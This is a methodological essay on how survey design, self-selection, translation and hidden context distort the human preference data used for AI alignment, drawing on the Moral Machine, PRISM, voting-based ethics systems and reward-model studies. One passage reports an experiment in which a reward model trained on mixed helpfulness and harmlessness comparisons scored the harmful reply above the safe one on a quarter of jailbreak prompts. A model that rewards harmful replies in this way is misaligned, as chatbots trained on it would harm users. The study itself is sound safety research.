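| PRISM | 1,500 people, 8,011 conversations | Prolific workers | born in 75 countries; English speakers only, disproportionately White, Western and educated |
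| Community Alignment | about 15,000 people | YouGov | five countries; 66% of comparisons not in English |
| *PLURAL* | about 500,000 synthetic comparisons | a nationally representative survey of 92 countries | 20 countries so far |

The volunteer project had almost nine times as many people as PRISM but an even more lopsided sex ratio than the Moral Machine. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues set up 33 country studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. They also recruited samples in the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Those samples made the data more representative within both countries but tilted the whole dataset towards them, and AI research already overrepresents both.

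Kirk and colleagues then tested how much the choice of participants matters. In a simulation, they let groups from the American sample pick the language model they rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, while others were 100 people who were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model. All-male groups tended to pick models that suited the full sample less well than those picked by mixed groups of the same size. All-white groups did slightly better than mixed groups for the full sample, but worse for its non-white members.

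Even a perfectly representative sample would not have settled which model to choose, because the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others.

YouGov's involvement does not make Community Alignment a random sample. YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, and it supplied most respondents in the election survey in which Meng found the correlation of 0.005. Community Alignment still makes disagreement easier to study, because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

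Countries can contribute uneven amounts of data even when recruitment is deliberate. *PALMs* (2026) used Community Alignment to build 192,696 training comparisons for India and 105,999 for the United States. It trained a separate model for each country, so the imbalance did not give India more influence over the U.S. model. A single model trained on both sets would get 65% of its comparisons from India.

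*PLURAL* starts from a representative survey instead of relying on volunteers, and training on it brought models up to 27.7% closer to the target countries' cultural profiles than strong alternatives did. In a blind test, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. But the people surveyed never saw the dataset's scenarios, which were generated from their survey answers. The half a million comparisons could therefore be doubled without surveying anyone else.

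## Are differences between countries moral differences or measurement differences?

Visitors to the Moral Machine made somewhat different choices in different countries. Awad and colleagues interpret the differences as cultural. But people in two countries could hold the same views and still give different answers if the survey worked differently in each.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and calculated the nine AMCEs separately for each. They converted every AMCE to a standard score, the number of standard deviations a country lies above or below the average country. They then grouped countries with similar scores, using an algorithm that starts with each country on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. The last few merges leave three large clusters.

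| Cluster | Main members | How its preferences differ |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | stronger for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | weaker for the young and for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and places with French influence | stronger for the young, high status, women and the fit; weaker for humans over pets |

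The preferences for lawful pedestrians and for pedestrians over passengers were about equally strong in all three.

The clusters differ mainly in how strong their preferences are. In the published charts, every country's age effect lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so younger groups survived in roughly 65% to 85% of age dilemmas everywhere. The Moral Machine website's rescaled scores make such gaps look larger. For sparing the young, Ng and Kasneci list scores of 0.63 for the United States and 0.10 for China, but the two countries' actual choices differ by at most about 11 percentage points.

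A minimum of 100 respondents is also low for comparisons this fine. If 101 people each make the average of 17 decisions, only about 260 of those decisions are age dilemmas, so the margin of error on that country's age effect is about ±0.11. Standard scores make this worse because they give weak attributes as much influence as strong ones. Nearly all the country effects for staying on course lie between 0 and 0.1, so a small error there can move a country as far as a large difference in the age effect.

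The clusters do, however, partly match known cultural groups. Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine smaller clusters and compared these with the nine cultural groups of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on surveys of people's values. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, far more than in 1,000 random groupings. The mismatches are still considerable. One cluster contains France, Hungary, Mongolia and Morocco, and another includes Brazil, Poland and Russia.

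The effects also correlate with national statistics:

| National measure | Stronger preference for sparing | Rank correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | more characters, and the young | 0.43 to 0.50 | 87 |
| Rule of law | lawful pedestrians | about 0.3 | 122 |
| Income inequality | high-status characters | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | women | 0.29 | 104 |

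Awad and colleagues don't claim to know the causes, but they take these correlations as a sign that the data are valid despite self-selection. Random error would not correlate with income inequality, but an artifact could if it varied with national wealth, as the share of visitors using phones might. The two results for individualism are not independent evidence, because the preferences for saving more characters and for saving the young have a correlation of 0.65 across countries.

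### Classic trolley cases in 42 countries

The website also had a "Classic" mode with three trolley cases. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who had completed all three, from countries with at least 200 such users. Two of the cases were Switch and Footbridge, another name for the Push case. In the third, Loop, the side track leads back towards the five people, who survive only because the body of the person on that track stops the runaway boxcar.

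On average across countries, 81% of users accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. This consistent order is unlikely to be a measurement artifact, because a translation that made every sacrifice sound milder would raise all three figures without changing their order.

The same translation would change how a country compares with others, so the levels of acceptance, which varied considerably, are less reliable. The gap between Switch and Loop differed among countries with small samples but was similar among those with larger samples, as expected if the variation was due to chance. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with larger samples, so chance cannot explain that variation.

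Some differences between countries have held up in several studies. Awad and colleagues cite a survey in which Chinese participants accepted the sacrifice less often than Americans or Russians in all three cases. Self-selection cannot explain that result, because the survey used large random samples. Another study found Chinese participants less accepting than British participants in Switch, and in the website data they were again less accepting than Americans.

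Other differences have not been consistent across studies. One study found Russians less accepting than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but a larger comparison of Russians and Americans did not find this difference. The contrast between East and West also depends on which countries researchers choose. The United States is among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones, so earlier surveys that compared these countries may have exaggerated the contrast.

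Awad and colleagues link the levels of acceptance to relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships. It correlated with acceptance at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. People who endorse these sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. The researchers suggest that this pressure might change what people believe or only stop them from saying it. The first would be a moral difference between countries, and the second would be a measurement difference. Since visitors answered on a website and not in front of their friends, the second seems less likely, but the data can't rule it out.

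### What else could produce a gap

Even a careful translation of the Moral Machine could differ in tone from the original. Awad and colleagues tested for an effect of language by repeating the clustering with only the decisions visitors made without opening the written description. The three clusters reappeared, with small changes that mostly involved countries with links to France. This rules out the description as the main cause, but not the wording of the question or the instructions. A comparison within one language is more convincing. Visitors in Spain and Latin America had the same Spanish version, yet Spain is not in the Southern cluster with most of Latin America.

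People may also interpret the pictures differently. All the effects were larger among visitors who had opened the description, so some who hadn't probably misread the icons. But the visitors who opened it may also have been more careful. If visitors in one country more often failed to recognise an icon as an executive, the preference for high status would look weaker there.

Careless clicking has a similar effect. If visitors click the wrong outcome with probability e, the AMCE shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true value. An age effect of 0.49 becomes 0.44 if 5% of clicks are wrong and 0.34 if 15% are, which is a large gap for this dataset. But wrong clicks weaken every preference, so if differences in carelessness caused most of the variation between countries, those with weak age effects should also have weak species effects. Across the 130 countries, the correlation between the two effects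 was almost zero, so differences in carelessness probably explain little. This argument does not apply to misread icons, because people everywhere could recognise a dog but disagree about who looks like an executive.

Local samples may differ as well. The website was only in English for its first five months, so early visitors in Japan or Brazil had to be able to use an English site.

People's habits in using answer scales hardly matter for the Moral Machine's dilemmas, but they can distort ratings. Suppose people in two countries mildly approve of an act, but those in one country tend to rate it 4 out of 6 and those in the other 5. The averages will differ by about a point even though people hold the same view. Comparing two ratings by the same person removes this problem if the habit shifts both by the same amount.

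Answering in a foreign language can also change moral choices. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa and colleagues (2014) gave people trolley cases in either their native language or a foreign one. Those using the foreign language were more willing to push the man off the footbridge, but language made little difference in the Switch case. The researchers suggested that a foreign language provokes a weaker emotional reaction.

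Reading in a foreign language could have affected the 42-country data, because the website had only ten languages and showed a written description with every trolley case. In Asia, average acceptance was highest in Vietnam, Israel, Turkey and India, and lowest in South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China. The site offered Korean, Japanese and Chinese, but not Vietnamese, Hebrew, Turkish or Hindi, so a foreign-language effect that raised acceptance would produce a similar ranking.

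The evidence for the foreign-language explanation is mixed, however. The effect should appear mainly in Footbridge, but relational mobility predicted acceptance in all three cases. Within Asia, its correlation with acceptance in Switch was 0.95, though the margin of error implies that only about six countries were involved. The pattern is also missing in Europe, where visitors from Britain, Portugal, Ireland and France were among the most accepting even though they could read the cases in their own language. A foreign-language effect also cannot easily explain the gap between the United States and China, since the site offered both English and Chinese.

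### Testing whether a question measures the same thing

Apart from differences in who answered, all these explanations describe a failure of measurement invariance, the property that a question measures the same thing in every group that answers it. As a formula:

P(answer | view, country) = P(answer | view)

That is, two people with the same view have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever country they live in. Countries can still differ in how common each view is.

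Researchers can't observe views directly, so testing this requires a model of how views produce answers. A simple one uses the logistic curve F from the Bradley-Terry model:

P(approve) = F(a + b × view)

Here, a measures how easy a question is to approve of, and b measures how strongly the answer depends on the person's view. Invariance requires a and b to be the same in every country. A single question cannot test this, because if approval is lower in one country, either its people hold a different view or the question has a lower a there, and both explanations fit the answers equally well.

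If researchers ask several questions about the same view, they can look for differential item functioning, which means that people with the same view answer a particular question differently depending on their group. For example, if people in two countries judge ten dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, researchers can check whether people with the same view of such sacrifices judge any of the dilemmas differently depending on their country.

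1. The researchers set one dilemma aside and count how many of the other nine sacrifices each person approved.
2. They compare only people with the same count, for example those who approved five of the nine.
3. If 50% of these people approve the remaining sacrifice in one country and 30% do in the other, the dilemma probably works differently in the two countries.
4. They repeat this for every count and every dilemma.

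This test relies on most of the other dilemmas being invariant. If a translator softened the word for "kill" in all ten, people's counts would rise along with their answers to the tenth dilemma. The test would not detect the problem, and the effect of the softer wording would look like greater acceptance in the population.

The 42-country data allow only a rough test of invariance, using three cases. The gap between Switch and Loop is steady across countries, as invariance would predict. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varies, which could mean that some cultures object more strongly to using personal force, or that speakers of some languages understand the description of pushing someone differently.

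Asking people the same question again does not test invariance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with ratings of chatbot replies, where one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can give steady ratings for years because each is reporting a real preference, but they are rating different things. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tests for differential item functioning, comparisons of how answers to related questions cluster in each group, and interviews about how people understand the criteria. If the results show that people value different things, separate models may be appropriate, but if people understand the question differently, the developer needs a better question.

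### One model for everyone or one per country

Suppose visitors save the younger group 80% of the time in one country and 60% in another. A pooled model trained on equal numbers of answers from each, with no information about country, predicts 70%, which is wrong for both. Separate models for the two countries predict 80% and 60%. But if half of the gap comes from differences in how the survey was translated, the separate models learn that half too, and anyone using them will mistake it for a cultural difference.

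*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* uses a hierarchical model, in which each person has their own weights for features such as age, drawn from a distribution centred on the average weights of their group. When someone has given only a few answers, their estimated weights depend more on the group average. The paper illustrates this by estimating the shared norms of Danes from 1,287 answers by 99 respondents. The Moral Machine had no Danish version, so the estimate includes any effect of answering in a foreign language.

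Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, fitted a separate model for each of 197 countries using Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among more than two options. They grouped people by country because 13 answers are too few to model one person accurately, and cited the hierarchical model as evidence that grouping by country improves accuracy. That model's accuracy test, however, treated randomly selected visitors as a single group, so it shows that pooling people helps, but not that pooling them by country does.

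Chandak and colleagues then treated each country's model as a voter in 100 rounds of decisions, with 100 options per round. Each model voted for the option it scored highest. The researchers compared several ways of choosing a winner:

- The most popular option wins each round.
- One of five proportional rules aims to give groups of voters a share of the decisions that reflects their size.
- A single combined model, trained on 100 answers from every country, picks its own favourite.

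The combined model picked the same option as the popular vote in 84% of rounds. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly across countries. So even with equal amounts of training data, the combined model mostly chose the option the largest bloc preferred rather than blending the countries' views in proportion.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how much countries really disagree. Chandak and colleagues deliberately generated options on which the country models disagreed, because random options usually led to very similar preferences. That similarity is evidence that cultural differences are modest in most dilemmas. Selecting for disagreement also tends to select cases where the models are inaccurate, and some models were probably very inaccurate because they were based on little data. A country needed only a little over 100 answers to be included, or about eight sessions,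 whereas Awad and colleagues required 100 respondents.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, also fit one model per country to Moral Machine answers and treat each country as a voter. They study which options a society should rule out as unacceptable. One of their rules gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size, so a tenth of the voters who agree can block up to the tenth of the options they like least. This veto and the proportional rules protect countries whose answers are unusual. That is fair if the answers reflect what people there value, but if they reflect a translation or a misread icon, a country could block an option its people would have accepted.

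Country averages can also serve as targets for language models, which may require another round of translation. According to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), Jin and colleagues translated 1,000 trolley dilemmas into more than 100 languages to compare language models with human norms from different cultures. The Moral Machine collected its human answers in only ten languages. So for most of the 100-plus languages, a mismatch between model and country could come from the model's values, the new translation, or people having answered the original survey in a language other than their own.

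## How does an artifact pass through the fitting of a model?

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine answers to build a program that decides whom a self-driving car should spare. They reasoned that ethicists cannot agree on the right principles, so the car should do what society would choose in a vote. There is no time to hold a vote before a crash, so the program uses models of the voters to predict the result. The car would use the program only if it had no technical way to avoid the crash and the law did not settle whom to spare.

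They had an early version of the dataset, with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or 14 per person. The system works in four steps:

1. It describes each outcome with 23 numbers: whether the group is inside the car, whether it is crossing legally, how many of each of the 20 characters it contains, and the total number of characters.
2. It fits a separate Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers, choosing the weights that make those answers most likely. An outcome's score is the sum of its 23 numbers, each multiplied by its weight.
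3. It averages the 1.3 million sets of weights into one set.
4. In a crash, it scores each possible outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

Step 2 fits each person's weights to only 14 answers. The total number of characters is the sum of the other 20 counts, so it adds no information, but that still leaves 22 weights to estimate. With fewer answers than weights, some set of weights will usually reproduce all of a person's answers, even if the person answered by tossing a coin. Doubling those weights makes the same answers more likely under the model, so there is no best fit, and the software has to stop at some arbitrary size. Noothigattu and colleagues don't describe how their software did this.

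They accept that 14 comparisons may be too few, and suggest the hierarchical model from *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* as a remedy. That paper fitted models to eight of each respondent's answers and tested them on the other five. The hierarchical model improved as the sample grew from 4 to 128 people, while models fitted to each person separately did not. But pooling people's answers only reduces random error, so an artifact that affects everyone remains in the group average.

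### What the 98.2% accuracy measures

Noothigattu and colleagues report that their system is 98.2% accurate when it chooses between two outcomes and 95.1% accurate when it chooses among ten. They measured this on 3,000 generated test dilemmas. For each one, they sampled from the fitted voter models, let these models vote, and checked whether the average model picked the winner.

The 98.2% therefore shows that averaging the weights in step 3 loses little. It does not measure how well the system matches any person's answers. If an artifact had made every voter model favour passengers, the average model would favour them too, and the agreement would still be perfect. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test step 2 the same way on real data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen.

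They tested step 2 on simulated voters instead, whose true weights they knew. With 10 features, the fitted models picked the right winner from five options 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% of the time when each made 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%. The real data are harder to fit than any of these cases because they have 23 features and only 14 comparisons per person. The simulated voters also followed the Thurstone-Mosteller model exactly, and their answers had no artifacts.

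A better test is to compare the model's predictions with people's answers that it has not seen. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, did this with 15,226,477 answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted models to 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest. But the test answers came from the same website as the training answers, with the same wording and forced choice, so a model that has learned an artifact will predict them better than one that has not.

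### Does the noise cancel out?

Noothigattu and colleagues recognise that some visitors were poorly informed or hasty, but believe that "much of this noise cancels out" when the system combines the voter models. They are right about the error that comes from fitting a model to a few answers, which makes some people's weights too high and others' too low. Averaging over many people removes most of this error. In their simulation, doubling the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy at 30 comparisons from 84.3% to 89.3%. If the errors in 1.3 million people's weights were independent and equally likely to go either way, averaging would make them more than 1,100 times smaller.

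Random answers instead move the result towards an even split, however many people answer, like the slips in the drug example. Suppose people would spare the younger group 80% of the time, but 20% of all answers are random clicks. The younger group is then spared in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74% of the dilemmas. In a Thurstone-Mosteller model, the score for being the younger group drops from 0.84 to 0.64.

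This shrinkage can change the car's decisions only if some weights shrink more than others. The car picks the option with the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by three quarters doesn't change which one is highest.

Suppose people spare the younger group 80% of the time and the lawful group 77% of the time, which gives scores of 0.84 and 0.74. If a younger group is crossing illegally and an older group legally, the car should spare the younger one. But on a small phone screen, it may be harder to tell a boy from a man than to see a red light. If this makes 20% of the answers about age random, the score for age falls to 0.64 and the car spares the older group.

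Random answers can also make some people count for less than others in an average. Imagine three people with equally firm views. One favours the old and answers carefully, choosing the older group 95% of the time, which gives a score of 1.64 for the old. The other two favour the young but click at random on half of the questions. They choose the younger group 72.5% of the time, which gives each a score of 0.60 for the young. The average is (1.64 − 0.60 − 0.60) / 3 = 0.15 in favour of the old, although two of the three favour the young.

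The example assumes that each person gives enough answers to show how steady they are. With 14 answers each, the two careless people might get weights as large as anyone's, but those weights would be partly haphazard and would tend to cancel against other people's in the average, so the careless pair's real preferences would still have less influence. Answers can also be unsteady for reasons other than carelessness, since the models fitted to separate sessions of kidney decisions also disagreed with one another.

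Some strange answers are too consistent to be random. In one dilemma that Agrawal and colleagues examined, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. More than 99% of the 649 participants let it kill the four people. The models predicted the opposite. Agrawal and colleagues think the answers are probably noise, but random clicks would push the result towards an even split.

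The number of answers is also suspicious. The site could generate about 540,000 dilemmas with four people on one side and four pets on the other, and each should have received about two answers on average. A recording fault, or one visitor or program answering the same dilemma hundreds of times, would explain the 649 answers better than carelessness. Such a fault has little effect on a model fitted to 15 million answers, but its effects would not cancel out if it shifted many dilemmas in the same direction.

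### When an artifact becomes attached to a feature

An artifact distorts a model more if it usually favours the same kind of option. Suppose people have no preference between passengers and pedestrians but let the car stay on course 60% of the time, and staying on course spares the passengers in 80% of the dilemmas. Passengers then survive in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 of the dilemmas. A model that includes a term for passengers but not for staying on course will show a preference for passengers that people don't have, which statisticians call confounding.

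| Dilemmas in which inaction spares the passengers | Passengers survive | Fitted score for passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 44% | −0.15 |

People's views are the same in all three rows. In the middle row, the pull towards inaction favours neither group, just as a habit of clicking on the left favours neither patient when researchers shuffle the sides. The pull cancels because of how the researchers designed the dilemmas, not because of how many people answered.

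A model can also separate the effect of inaction from a preference for passengers if it has a term for inaction. In the first row, passengers survive 60% of the time when inaction spares them and 40% when it doesn't. A model with both terms would give inaction a score of 0.25 and passengers a score of zero. The data must contain both kinds of dilemma, because if inaction always spared the passengers, no model could separate the two effects.

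The voting system's features include no term for staying or swerving, so whether it learned a false preference depends on how the Moral Machine generated its dilemmas. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, the Moral Machine randomly chose which group would die if the car stayed on course, regardless of who was in the car or what the signal showed. The data therefore match the middle row. The preference for inaction was also small. Even if inaction had always spared the passengers, this preference alone would have led people to spare them in only 53% of choices.

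The balance holds for the whole dataset but not for each visitor. A visitor who judged nine dilemmas with passengers had an 18% chance that inaction spared the same side in at least seven of them. Such a lopsided set could make that visitor's fitted weights misleading, but equally many visitors had sets lopsided the other way, so these errors cancel when the system averages the weights.

Leaving out inaction also means that the car swerves whenever swerving has the higher score, however small the difference. That is reasonable if the preference for inaction is an artifact. But many people believe that it is worse to kill by acting than by failing to act, and for them the system has left out a moral principle. Agrawal and colleagues treated the preference as a moral principle and gave their model a penalty for swerving. Whoever chooses the features therefore has to decide, before fitting the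 model, which patterns in the answers are moral views.

### A confound in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine's design has one real confound. Pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or where there is no signal, but passengers are not crossing. Suppose people are indifferent between passengers and pedestrians, except that they spare illegally crossing pedestrians only 30% of the time. If the three situations are equally common, people spare pedestrians in (50 + 50 + 30) / 3 = 43% of the dilemmas and seem to prefer passengers. Awad and colleagues avoided this error by comparing passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without a signal.

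The voting system used all the dilemmas, and its feature list encodes legality as a single number. Noothigattu and colleagues don't explain how they converted the three situations into that number. If they put "no signal" halfway between legal and illegal, then in the model, crossing legally must help pedestrians as much as crossing illegally hurts them. In the example, crossing legally doesn't help at all, so the closest fit would add about 0.17 to the passengers' score to compensate. The model would then predict that passengers win 57% of the dilemmas without a signal, although people are evenly split on those. Separate yes-or-no features for legal and illegal crossing would remove the error.

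### How 56% becomes a fixed rule

In the example with 80%, the artifact gave passengers 56% of the choices. A car that used the fitted model would pick the higher score, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, it would spare the passengers every time rather than in 56 crashes out of 100.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this step gives an acceptable winner under almost any standard voting rule, once the voters' models have been averaged into one. Elections also give the whole office to a candidate with 56% of the vote. A fixed rule may be fair if 56% of people really want cars to protect passengers, but if the six points above 50% come from an artifact, this step turns a small measurement error into a rule for every such crash.

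An artifact therefore either reverses a decision or leaves it unchanged. Suppose people truly favour pedestrians by 53 to 47, and an artifact adds six points for passengers. The data then favour passengers by 53 to 47, and the car's decision reverses. If people had favoured pedestrians by 75 to 25, the same artifact would not have changed the decision. Decisions are most vulnerable where people are closely divided, which is also where a single person's answers are least steady.

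Language models can amplify small differences in a similar way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey co-written by Ariel Procaccia, one of the voting system's designers, describe how this happens when developers train a language model on a reward model's scores. In an idealised version of this training, the probability of each reply changes according to

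new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose 56% of raters prefer one of two replies, and the language model was equally likely to give either. A Bradley-Terry model puts the preferred reply ahead by ln(56/44) = 0.24. With β = 1, the language model gives that reply 56% of the time. With β = 10 it does so 92% of the time, and with β = 20, 99%.

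The amplification can also happen before any model is fitted. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote among the raters of each pair and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. A 56 to 44 split then enters the training data only as a preference for the majority's choice.

### What averaging does to minorities

Even without artifacts, averaging people's weights does not give each group proportionate influence. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed the voting system's averaging step in a population with a majority and a minority, where everyone in each group has the same weights.

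A set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, with one direction for each feature. If all the arrows have the same length and the dilemmas are spread evenly in every direction, two groups disagree more often the wider the angle between their arrows. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of the dilemmas, and at 180 degrees on all of them. The average arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. The minority gets its way in this share of the disputed dilemmas:

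angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

If a minority of 30% has an arrow at 90 degrees to the majority's, the average arrow goes 0.7 in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's, which puts it 23 degrees from the majority's. The minority therefore wins 23/90, or 26%, of the disputed dilemmas. The next table repeats the calculation for other angles. Its last column also includes the shrinkage from random answers, by halving the minority's weights.

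| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won if its weights are half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 13% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 10% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 5% |

The minority loses influence as the disagreement grows, which is when it has the most at stake. Noise would halve the minority's weights only if almost half of its answers were random, which would make an 80 to 20 preference look like 66 to 34. Smaller differences in noise also reduce its influence, and they could arise if its members used small screens or answered in a foreign language more often than the majority did.

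Feffer and colleagues judge averaging by whether each group's influence is proportional to its size, which is a demanding standard. If the two groups voted dilemma by dilemma, the majority would win every dispute, so averaging is better for the minority than majority rule. Real populations are also more varied than two uniform groups. In the Moral Machine data, the average model chose differently from most of the fitted voter models in fewer than 2% of two-way choices.

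The results are worse for the minority if people answer strategically. A majority that knows what the minority will report can exaggerate in the opposite direction, so that the average matches the majority's true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that when neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority gets its way wherever the two groups disagree. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to answer strategically because their answers would not control real cars, but people might do so if they knew that their answers would.

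Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in this two-group population the majority then always wins. Using the weights of one person picked at random gives each group a chance proportional to its size, but it leaves a serious public decision to luck.

### What happens to context that nobody recorded

The voting system fits a separate model to each person, but developers of language models usually pool everyone's answers and fit one reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what such a model learns when the answers depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the model. Examples include the respondent's identity, the day of the week and the instructions the respondent received. Most survey artifacts fit this definition.

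A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairwise comparisons pooled from many people ranks options by their Borda count, which here means the share of people who prefer an option to each of the others, averaged over those other options. The proof of this result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a separate score for every option.

Fitting raises an option's score if the model predicts too few wins for it, and lowers the score if the model predicts too many. It stops when each option's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data, so an option that wins more often overall ends up with a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces the proof for language models.

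The Borda winner can differ from the option most people want. Suppose 100 people compare three patients who need the same kidney. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Patient | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to both of the others, but the fitted model puts B first. That may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks B last and 45 people rank A last. But the result also depends on how often the survey shows each patient. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a more general formula that weights each rival by how often the survey draws it. By that formula, B comes first if patient C makes up more than 10% of the patients drawn, and A comes first if C makes up less.

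The survey's designer can therefore change whether A or B wins by changing how often a third patient appears, even though nobody's views change. Halpern and colleagues point out that a version of this problem can arise by accident with chatbots. A language model often generates several near-identical replies to the same prompt, and adding paraphrases of one reply can change the scores of all the others.

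Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that hidden context is harmless if the disturbances it causes are independent and have the same distribution for every option. The learned ranking then matches the ranking by average utility, meaning how much the options are worth to people on average. This is a more exact version of the claim that noise cancels out. Ordinary slips of judgment can meet this condition, but a description that mentions killing for only one option violates it, because it disturbs only that option.

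Differences in how much people care can violate it too. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students, mostly from high-income families, apply to college. When comparing replies, most students prefer those that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favor those replies. This slightly helps the majority but greatly harms the students who need the money. The comparisons record which reply each person preferred but not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

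Most practical models calculate every score from the same set of weights instead of giving each option its own score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear model of this kind can rank two options in the wrong order even when every respondent agrees on which is better. This can happen because the weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and the weights that best fit the other comparisons can reverse that pair. The voting system's models are also linear, but nobody has shown that this happened with the Moral Machine data.

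Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect of unrecorded instructions in an experiment with Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. Some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one, but a reward model trained on both sets does not receive the raters' instructions as an input. The researchers trained one reward model on each set and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

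| Training data | Harmful reply scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters on which reply is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful reply higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks, although half of its training data came from raters who had been told to choose the more harmless reply. The raters' two instructions conflict on a jailbreak, because the harmful reply is usually the one that does what the user asked. The model had to fit a single score to answers to two different questions.

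## What happened when models were trained on answers collected in different ways?

Siththaranjan and colleagues used comparisons that Anthropic had already collected. Other researchers have asked people about the same items in several ways and trained a model on each set of answers, which is a cleaner test of whether survey design affects the model. The two main experiments, both from 2023, used models that are small by current standards and covered offensive tweets and broken rules rather than life-and-death dilemmas.

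### Five layouts for the same tweets

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked people whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They were following up an order effect that Beck and colleagues had reported in 2022. In the 2022 study, annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when they judged it first, but in only 39.3% when they judged offensive language first. Judging offensive language first did not make them find it more often (33.8%, against 35.4% when they judged it second).

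To test whether such differences affect a trained model, Kern and colleagues took 3,000 English tweets and recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific. Each person saw one of five layouts, chosen at random, and judged up to 50 tweets. Within each layout, three people judged each tweet. Everyone read the same definitions.

The researchers then trained a separate BERT model on each layout's answers to 2,250 of the tweets, and tested it on the other 750. BERT is a text classifier, here with about 110 million parameters. The accuracy figures below are averages over ten training runs, with each model tested on answers from all five layouts together. They show balanced accuracy, which averages the share of "yes" answers and the share of "no" answers that the model gets right, so guessing scores 50%.

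| Layout | Hate speech labels | Offensive language labels | Accuracy, hate speech | Accuracy, offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 80.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
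| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 79.4% |

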